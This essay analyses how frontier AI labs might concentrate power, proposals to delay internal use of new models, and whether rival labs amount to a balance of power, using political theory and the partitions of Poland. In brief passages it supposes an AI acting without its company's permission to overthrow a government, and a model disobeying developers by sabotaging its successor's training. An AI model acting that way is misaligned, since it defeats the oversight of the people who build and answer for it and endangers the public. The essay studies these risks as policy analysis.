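Their estimate of how large an AI workforce could be starts with a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company might use 40% of that capacity on average:

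**10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations a second**

Estimates of how much computation a human brain does range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers at once. Even a million would be close to the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and it is also uncertain whether AI will be that efficient by 2030.

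Some people think the danger is much closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays a forecast by Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The forecast is only about what AI could do. A company might never try to use it that way, but the AI might act without the company's permission.

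An AI lab is a company at a known address. It needs electricity, new chips, cooling water, bank accounts and permission to operate, and its executives live in a country whose police can arrest them. Cutting its power would stop its AI workers, even if it had millions of them. Weapons also need factories, materials and testing sites, which are harder to hide than a design.

This reply is convincing for 2026, when Anthropic suspended its flagship product because of a single government directive. It gets weaker as the state comes to depend on the labs. If hospitals, tax offices and air defences all run on lab A's models, shutting down lab A's data centres also shuts down those services. A government can limit this dependence by buying from several labs and keeping open-weight models running on its own computers. The open-weight models would be worse, but lab A couldn't switch them off.

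The reply also depends on officials wanting to stop the lab. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state, lab leaders and military officials among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. If a president and lab A's chief executive were working together, the government's control of electricity and police would protect the lab. Other people, such as judges, legislators and officers who refused illegal orders, would then have to stop them.

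The state therefore has the most power over labs while it can still function without their best models. Several proposals below would use that power to limit what a lab can do with a model that no one outside the lab has.

### Rules for models that labs use themselves

Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this.

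Patel would let a lab use a new model internally for most purposes, but not to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Labs could take as long as they needed to make a model safe before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic couldn't have used Mythos to develop new models unless Fable had also been on sale.

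Amodei proposes a law that would bar labs from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The law would not require labs to release the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 60 days of safety work before selling it. The table assumes that Cotra's rule would allow internal safety tests during those 60 days, and uses the longer version of Amodei's proposed wait.

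| Rule | Staff can use it for ordinary work | It can help build its successor | Customers can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 60 or never |
| Cotra | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Patel | Day 0 | Day 150 | Day 60 |
| Amodei's proposed law | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 60 or never |
| Anthropic's experiment | Day 0 | Day 14 | Day 60 or never |

Cotra's rule would nearly close the gap between labs and the public, since staff and customers would get each model on the same day. Under Patel's rule, staff could still have a 60-day lead in ordinary work, including hacking or financial trading, but the public would see every model long before it helped to build a better one. A lab could keep a model secret forever only if it didn't use the model in research. Amodei's rule would slow progress on internal models, which would give outsiders more time to catch up but wouldn't narrow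 the gap directly.

Cotra's and Patel's rules would tend to narrow the gap between rival labs, because if lab A had to sell its best model, lab B could study it and perhaps train on its answers. Under Amodei's rule, if every lab had to wait equally long, a lab three months behind would stay three months behind, but those months would matter less. For example, if the wait stretched the doubling time from one month to two, the leader's three-month advantage would fall from a factor of 8 to about 2.8.

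A waiting period that only one lab observes can reverse a small lead. If Anthropic is a week ahead of OpenAI and waits 14 days, OpenAI can start using an equally good model for research a week before Anthropic does. Rivals have shown little sign that they will wait too. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

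### How much time a wait would buy

Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if a lab kept to it throughout. These are all medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

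Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

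Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If each day of waiting produces roughly two days of delay, a lab would have to wait about six months with every new model to gain one year. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that 60 to 90 days falls well short of Amodei's own aim.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links Anthropic's choice of a 14-day wait to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Amodei says that the wait may grow, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Mowshowitz objects more broadly to relying on Anthropic's example. He thinks that its idea of best practice is still woefully inadequate, and that it encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety work. Rivals that copied the 14-day wait would be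 waiting only a quarter to a sixth as long as Amodei recommends.

### Misuse, cheating and foreign rivals

The main objection to Cotra's and Patel's rules is that they would put dangerous models on sale. A user who kept trying different prompts might eventually get a model to help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a lab that can't trust its safeguards to hold when the public uses a model certainly shouldn't trust that model to build its successor.

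His comparison works well for a model that might disobey its developers, since such a model could sabotage its successor's training, but less well for misuse. A lab can vet a few hundred researchers and read everything they ask the model, but it can't do the same for millions of customers, so a model could be reasonably safe in the lab and still too dangerous to sell. The test may also be less informative than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia, who otherwise supports the rule, doubts that 90 days on the market without incident would show that a model was safe to use in research.

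Anthropic is now doing nearly the opposite of what Patel wants. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. Constantin adds that the pause will last until the company's classifiers get better at catching misuse. During the pause, a new model can still start helping with its successor after 14 days. The pause may well prevent some attacks, but the public has to wait for new models while research continues.

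A lab could also obey a release rule without giving outsiders much. It could charge a price that only a few banks can pay, or block so many requests that the model is useless to a hospital's security team. Fable 5 would have counted as a public release in June, although it routed most cybersecurity questions to an older model. A law would have to say how much of a model's ability a lab may withhold from the public version, and lawmakers would struggle to set that limit without making misuse easier.

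These rules are all hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily see which model a lab's researchers are using. Cotra thinks a third party would have to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a detailed plan for a related rule, which would allow only safety tests of a model during a waiting period. The lab would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, then wait at least ten days before using that version for anything else. The minimum could later rise to 90 days. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one named version, for example to stop another model that was already causing damage.

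The plan also deals with labs that might try to avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into small ones. Suppose the rule covers any model that is at least 3 points better than the last, and a lab makes five improvements of 1 point each. If the auditor compares each version with the one before, the lab never has to wait. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so the third improvement would trigger the rule. A fingerprint can't reveal a model that the lab never registered, so to find one the auditor would need the lab's computing records and probably help from its staff.

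None of this would bind a Chinese developer. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would set US labs back about four months. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones on the market by roughly that much on average. US labs have some extra room because their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and foreign developers who train on American models' answers would slow down too. But Cotra's and Patel's rules would give those developers more to copy. Patel would let public models refuse AI research, which would limit their direct use in building rivals but wouldn't prevent all distillation.

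Amodei thinks the US can slow down somewhat and hold back China in other ways, and he supports three bills on chips to do so. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than any US lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US was serious. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would restart research but go only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

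Lifland would also rather directly limit the computing power that labs use for AI research than follow Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capability. Amodei's approach would require officials to make disputed judgements about which models were too dangerous, and the science for doing so is still poor. Lifland sees huge problems with giving the government power to block internal training and use, but he supports it because he thinks it would be better than leaving companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

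## Whether a few hidden frontiers make a balance of power

Lab B can restrain lab A in some ways, and so can a government with the power to block a training run. Whether "balance of power" is a good name for this depends on what a balance should protect. Political scientists have argued about what a balance among states should protect, and writers on constitutions, markets and freedom have faced similar questions about powerful groups that check one another.

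### What a balance among states protects

In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), a founding text of modern international relations, Hans Morgenthau used the term "balance of power" in four senses: a policy, an actual situation, a roughly equal distribution of power, and any distribution of power at all. He thought a balance should keep the system of states stable and its members independent, but he didn't think small states could rely on it. In his account, small states have stayed independent because great powers balanced one another around them (as in Belgium), because one great power protected them (as in Central America), or because nobody much wanted to conquer them.

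Kenneth Waltz built a stricter theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It applies when no authority stands above the states and the states want to survive. A state may not survive if it lets a rival grow too strong, so states arm themselves or join forces with others. Waltz expected balances to form even if no state wanted one and every state was trying to dominate the rest. He didn't claim that any particular balance would last or that states would stay at peace. He wrote mainly about great powers because he thought they set the conditions for everyone else.

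In *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955), Edward Gulick studied what European statesmen thought they were doing. He wrote that their basic aim "was to insure the survival of independent states", and they tried to stop any one state from becoming dominant. They used alliances, interventions and, if necessary, war, so a balance could work as intended without keeping the peace. They also used *reciprocal compensation*, in which one state's gain entitled its rivals to gains of their own.

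In *The "Balance of Power" System*, Schroeder (1975) takes the more generous view that an equilibrium is the best way both to prevent violent conflict and to protect each state's independence. But he also lists compensation among the ways to reach an equilibrium, and somebody has to provide that compensation.

Morton Kaplan's *System and Process in International Politics* (1957) is more explicit about who is safe. Under his rules for a balance of power, states should stop fighting rather than eliminate an "essential" state, and should let other states join the essential group. Unlike a hospital, labs A, B and C are essential in this sense, because removing one would change what the others can do.

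Statesmen also had to measure power before they could balance it. Gulick thought a statesman in 1750 or 1815 could probably judge a foreign state's power better than a statesman of the 1950s could, if he knew the size of its armies, who led them and how rich its ruler was. Lab B can count some of lab A's chips, but it can't see how well lab A uses them.

Morgenthau warned that a state unsure of its rival's strength wants a margin of safety in case it has underestimated the rival. Suppose lab B estimates lab A's strength at 100, but the estimate could be 20% too low. Lab A's real strength could then be 125, so lab B won't feel safe until it reaches 125. Lab A reasons the same way about lab B. They can't both be 25% ahead, so two labs that would settle for equality may race for superiority.

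### How three rivals divided Poland

In the eighteenth century, Poland-Lithuania was one of the largest but weakest countries in Europe. A single member of its parliament could block legislation, a right called the *liberum veto*. Peter the Great of Russia and Frederick William I of Prussia agreed to preserve this constitution because it kept the king and the army weak. Their successors continued the policy.

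In 1768 the Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia. Russia's series of victories alarmed Austria and Prussia, because neither wanted Russia to control the Balkans and the Black Sea. According to *The eighteenth century international system* (Sofka, 2001), Frederick II of Prussia proposed in 1771 that Russia and Prussia take Polish land, so that Catherine II of Russia would have a reason to expand somewhere he could watch her. The next year, Russia, Prussia and Austria eased their dispute over Ottoman land by taking about a third of Poland's territory.

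Morgenthau treats the partitions as a clear case of compensation. In an example with invented numbers, three rivals have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and a weaker neighbour has 20.

| | Before | Rival A takes everything | The rivals share in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| Rival B | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Rival C | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Weaker neighbour | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C together, compared with A | 1.5 times as strong | Equal | 1.5 times as strong |

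If rival A takes the neighbour alone, B and C lose their advantage over A and have a strong reason to object. If all three divide the neighbour among themselves, B and C can restrain A exactly as well as before. The neighbour is gone, but any measure of the balance among the rivals would show no change.

Real shares were harder to compare. In the 1772 partition of Poland, Russia got the most land and Austria the most people. Prussia got the least of both, but its share connected East Prussia to the rest of Prussia's territory and gave it control over much of Poland's river trade.

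Poland then tried to find a protector among its rivals. It signed a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790 and abolished the liberum veto in 1791. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. After a failed Polish uprising, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795. Poland didn't regain full independence until 1918.

Other great powers might have intervened. Sofka describes how the French foreign minister proposed in 1773 that France and Britain work together to restrict Russian expansion. King George III welcomed the idea at first, but his ministers rejected it.

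A ministry that relies on lab B to defend it from lab A faces some of the difficulties Poland faced in 1790. Lab B would object if lab A alone took over the running of hospitals, tax collection and air defence, because lab A would become much stronger. It might not object if lab A took the hospitals, lab B the tax system and lab C the air defences, because no lab would gain much on the others. Each public service would still depend on one company.

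### What historians dispute

People disagreed from the start about whether the partitions of Poland followed or broke the rules of the balance of power. The British politician Edmund Burke called the first partition a great breach in Europe's political system. Friedrich von Gentz, a Prussian writer who later advised the Austrian government, complained in 1806 that the three powers had used the language of balance to defeat the purpose of a balance. In their view, the partitions show the system failing rather than working as it normally does.

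Historians disagree about motives. In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), Schroeder argued that politics in central and eastern Europe at the time fitted balance-of-power assumptions, although he considered the first partition of Poland mainly a by-product of other events. Sofka thinks this is misleading. He argues that all the major powers wanted primacy, and that a rough balance was at most an unintended result. Austria, for instance, fought the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) to dismember Prussia. Catherine would have preferred to dominate all of Poland, but accepted a partition because she didn't want to risk a war in central Europe while fighting in the Balkans.

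Sofka's evidence counts against Gulick's view that statesmen deliberately aimed for a balance. It counts much less against Waltz, who expected balances to form among states that want to dominate. The statesmen's motives also made little difference to the Poles, who lost their country.

But motives and means matter for predicting how long restraint will last. Sofka argues that eighteenth-century rulers fought limited wars mainly because they lacked money and soldiers. Then revolutionary France reformed its taxes and introduced mass conscription, which let Napoleon attempt what earlier rulers had lacked the means to attempt. Labs may likewise look restrained because computing power is expensive and experiments are slow. If so, a lab whose AI researchers suddenly became much faster might stop behaving like its rivals. Defenders of balance-of-power theory can reply that other states eventually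 defeated Napoleon. But those wars lasted more than twenty years, and rival labs might have only a few months to respond to a fast-growing lead.

### Rival branches that depend on the same voters

The encyclopedia article *Balance of Power* connects the balance between states with the checks and balances inside a government, since both restrain people who might otherwise abuse their power, but it also says the two ideas differ in important ways. James Madison's explanation of American checks and balances in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) makes one difference especially clear.

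Madison wanted each branch of government to act independently, so he wanted each to have as little say as possible in choosing the others' members. He thought officials also needed personal motives and legal means, such as the president's veto, to resist when another branch went too far. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he supported splitting it into two chambers.

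Yet he called dependence on the people "the primary control on the government" and described rivalry between branches as one of the "auxiliary precautions". Congress and the president can restrain each other, and voters can replace both.

Labs have the ambition but few of the legal means to check one another. Lab B can't veto lab A's training run or demand to see its records. The labs also don't answer to a common electorate. Customers can take their money elsewhere, which resembles voting, but a bank's spending counts for far more than a patient's. If Congress or a court stops lab A, the public has a kind of Madisonian protection, but it comes from the government and would exist even if lab A had no rivals.

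Madison also hoped that a large country would contain so many interests that a majority would rarely unite to oppress everyone else. He warned that where a stronger faction can easily unite against a weaker one, people are hardly safer than without a government. Three or four labs are very few factions, and they already share an interest in avoiding certain kinds of regulation.

### Checks from across the market

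In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that economists should look for restraint on large companies among the people they buy from and sell to, rather than among their competitors. He called the power that develops there *countervailing power*. He observed that a few large companies dominated many American industries and often avoided price wars with one another, much as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. But large retail chains bargained down the prices of big manufacturers, and the retailer Sears got its tyres for roughly a third less than the market price. Unions likewise bargained with big employers.

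This check depends on how much of a lab's revenue the customers provide. Suppose one hospital provides 0.1% of lab A's revenue. If it threatens to leave, lab A has little reason to care. Two hundred such hospitals provide 20%, and if they negotiate together, they can demand a security audit, a long notice period before lab A withdraws a model, or early access to its best defensive tools. Galbraith thought governments should often help weaker groups organise, as US labour law had helped unions.

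In 1954 George Stigler, the economist whose theory of secret price cuts explains why cartels break up, doubted that a powerful buyer and a powerful seller would protect the public when they could divide the profits between themselves. Sears had to pass some of its savings on to drivers only because it competed with other shops. A group of hospitals could likewise bargain for cheaper AI and keep the savings, so patients would still depend on competition or regulation to share in them.

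Galbraith also acknowledged that buyers lose their power when demand greatly exceeds supply, because the seller can easily find other buyers. Leading labs are in the seller's position when computing power is scarce.

Large buyers share outsiders' interests, so they could still get something that rival labs have no reason to offer. But most contracts cover the models a lab sells. To influence an internal model, the hospitals would have to make inspection of it a condition of buying the public one, and lab A would have to need their money enough to agree.

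### Peace among the privileged

In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast explain why many societies reserve valuable opportunities for an elite. In what they call a *limited access order*, powerful groups divide privileges such as land, trade and the right to form organisations among themselves. This leaves everyone else with less, but it gives the groups a reason not to fight, since fighting would destroy the privileges. Svolik's distinction between sharing power among insiders and controlling everyone else also applies here.

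Suppose two armed groups each earn 50 from a protected trade. Either could gain 15 by attacking the other, but fighting would end the trade, so neither attacks. If anyone can join the trade and profits fall to 10 each, attacking becomes worthwhile. The groups therefore have a selfish reason to keep newcomers out, and also a less selfish one, because restricting the trade helps keep the peace.

In an *open access order*, anyone who meets general conditions can start a company or a political party. North, Wallis and Weingast argue that elites can move towards this once three conditions hold:

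- The law applies reliably among the elites themselves.
- Organisations, including the state, outlive the people who run them.
- Political leaders have unified control of the armed forces.

Elites may then find it useful to turn personal privileges into general rights, which they can later extend to others. In the early nineteenth-century United States, people usually needed a special act of a state legislature to form a corporation, which favoured those with connections. Over the following decades, states increasingly let anyone who met standard requirements register one.

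Access to powerful AI models can change in a similar way. Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing, so a hospital could join only if the company invited it. Anthropic's later verification programmes let organisations apply, which comes closer to open access if the company publishes its criteria, applies them equally to everyone and can't quietly drop them when its leadership changes. Wider access would also be less dangerous if governments kept control of offensive cyber weapons and enforced the same rules on every lab. The work of North, Wallis and Weingast partly supports the fear of opening access too soon, because removing privileges before anyone controls violence can restart the fighting.

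The comparison has limits, because the leading American labs operate in a country where people can legally start an AI company. Newcomers mostly lack chips, money and experienced staff rather than permission. A high price isn't an elite privilege, but a safety rule that only the largest labs can satisfy could become one.

### Several possible masters

Even a peaceful and generous group of labs could have too much power over everyone else. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why in *Republicanism* (1997), where he defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider that person's interests. An enslaved person with a kind master may never receive a cruel order, but is still unfree because the master could give one at any time.

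If the enslaved person has three kind masters instead of one, any of them can still interfere. The masters might quarrel, and one might stop another from giving a cruel order, but the enslaved person has no right to make any of them do so. Pettit's idea therefore extends the moral objection from a single AI project to several, since having several doesn't necessarily make anyone outside them free.

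Customers gain some freedom from being able to switch labs. Karl Marx argued in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) that a worker can leave any particular employer but not employers as a class. Pettit is more optimistic about markets and thinks that a worker who can easily find another job isn't at the mercy of any one employer. Similarly, a hospital that can move its records and software from lab A to lab B within a day is much freer than one that would need two years. But it is still exposed to anything all the labs do, such as withholding their best models or reserving the right to cut off any customer without giving a reason.

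Pettit describes two ways to reduce domination. People can have enough power to defend themselves, which he calls *reciprocal power*, or a constitution can take away others' ability to interfere arbitrarily. A hospital with tools nearly as good as lab A's has some reciprocal power. A law that requires lab A to justify cutting off the hospital, and lets the hospital appeal to a court, gives it constitutional protection. A small gap between internal and public models isn't enough if the labs can end access whenever they like. Open-weight models help because the labs can't switch them off.

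### Applying the tests

The most basic test, from international relations theory, is whether others can stop an actor that tries to dominate. Gulick and Morgenthau also ask whether rivals can see one another's strength. Madison, Galbraith and Pettit would ask whether people outside the powerful group can resist it. In Kaplan's work and the theory of limited access orders, the entry of newcomers is also important.

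| Test | One lab far ahead | Several labs with hidden models | Several labs with a small public gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others stop a bid for dominance? | Only the state, while it remains stronger | Probably, if rivals or the state notice in time and choose to act | More likely, because more people can notice and respond |
| Can outsiders resist? | Through law, money and force, with much weaker AI | The same, with better AI if a rival lends it | Yes, with AI nearly as good, if their access is secure |
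| Can others see its strength? | Mostly through leaks and what it discloses | Partly, and rivals understand more than the public | Mostly, because public models are a good guide |
| Can newcomers enter? | Hardly | With difficulty, since they have little to copy | More easily, though chips still cost a great deal |

Several labs with hidden models do better than one lab on the first test, and somewhat better on the others. The least reliable improvement is in outsiders' ability to resist, because it depends on a rival lab choosing to help them. A small gap between public and internal models gives hospitals and ministries some ability of their own, but it also gives attackers better tools, so it doesn't make outsiders safer in every way.

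The importance of each test depends on the concern. If the fear is that lab A's chief executive will seize control of the country, the most important test is whether anyone can stop the attempt. Outsiders' ability to resist matters more for high prices, poor security or sudden loss of access, since a lab can cause all three without trying to dominate its rivals.

### The case for calling it a balance

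Waltz's theory offers the best argument that several labs with hidden models form a balance of power. The theory doesn't require openness, good intentions or fair treatment of the weak. The labs want to survive, they watch one another, and each invests heavily when a rival seems to be getting ahead. If lab A tried to rule everyone, it would have to rule labs B and C too, and they would resist for their own sake. A hospital would benefit from their resistance even if neither lab cared about it, much as Belgium benefited from the rivalry between the great powers around it.

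Hidden strength doesn't necessarily rule out a balance either. The United States and the Soviet Union kept many of their weapons programmes secret, and around 1960 many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles, yet neither country came to dominate the other.

Poland is also an imperfect comparison for today's outsiders, because it was nearly defenceless against the armies of Russia, Prussia and Austria. In 2026, governments still have the police and soldiers, and they can cut off the electricity and chips that labs depend on. As long as this remains true, three labs can't divide a country among themselves as the three empires divided Poland.

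### The case against

The governments' armies also weaken the argument from Waltz. His theory applies where no authority stands above the rivals, but courts and police stand above the labs. Lab B can complain, compete and offer help, but a government has to stop lab A. So if lab A is under control today, that is largely because of the balance between labs and the state, which equality among rival labs doesn't maintain by itself.

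If the labs did outgrow the state, Waltz's theory would fit them better, but outsiders would be worse off. The labs would be much more like the great powers that partitioned Poland, and could stay level with one another for years while dividing up public services, contracts and political influence. Lab B's self-interest protects a hospital if lab A tries to dominate everyone, but not if lab B gets a share.

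The Cold War comparison is also too comforting. A country with fewer nuclear weapons could still deter an attack if enough of them would survive to destroy the attacker's cities, but a lab that falls behind has no obvious equivalent deterrent.

The case for calling a few hidden frontiers a balance of power is stronger if the phrase means only that no lab can dominate the other labs, and weaker if it means that others can stop an actor from dominating anyone, including people outside the labs. Using the phrase for both makes a claim about competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sound like a promise to their customers. "A balance among the labs" would be more accurate, if their internal models are about equally capable. It could reasonably be called a balance with the public only if outsiders had protection that didn't depend on a rival lab's goodwill, such as secure access to models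 nearly as good as the labs' own, or a government that could inspect the internal models and stop their use.
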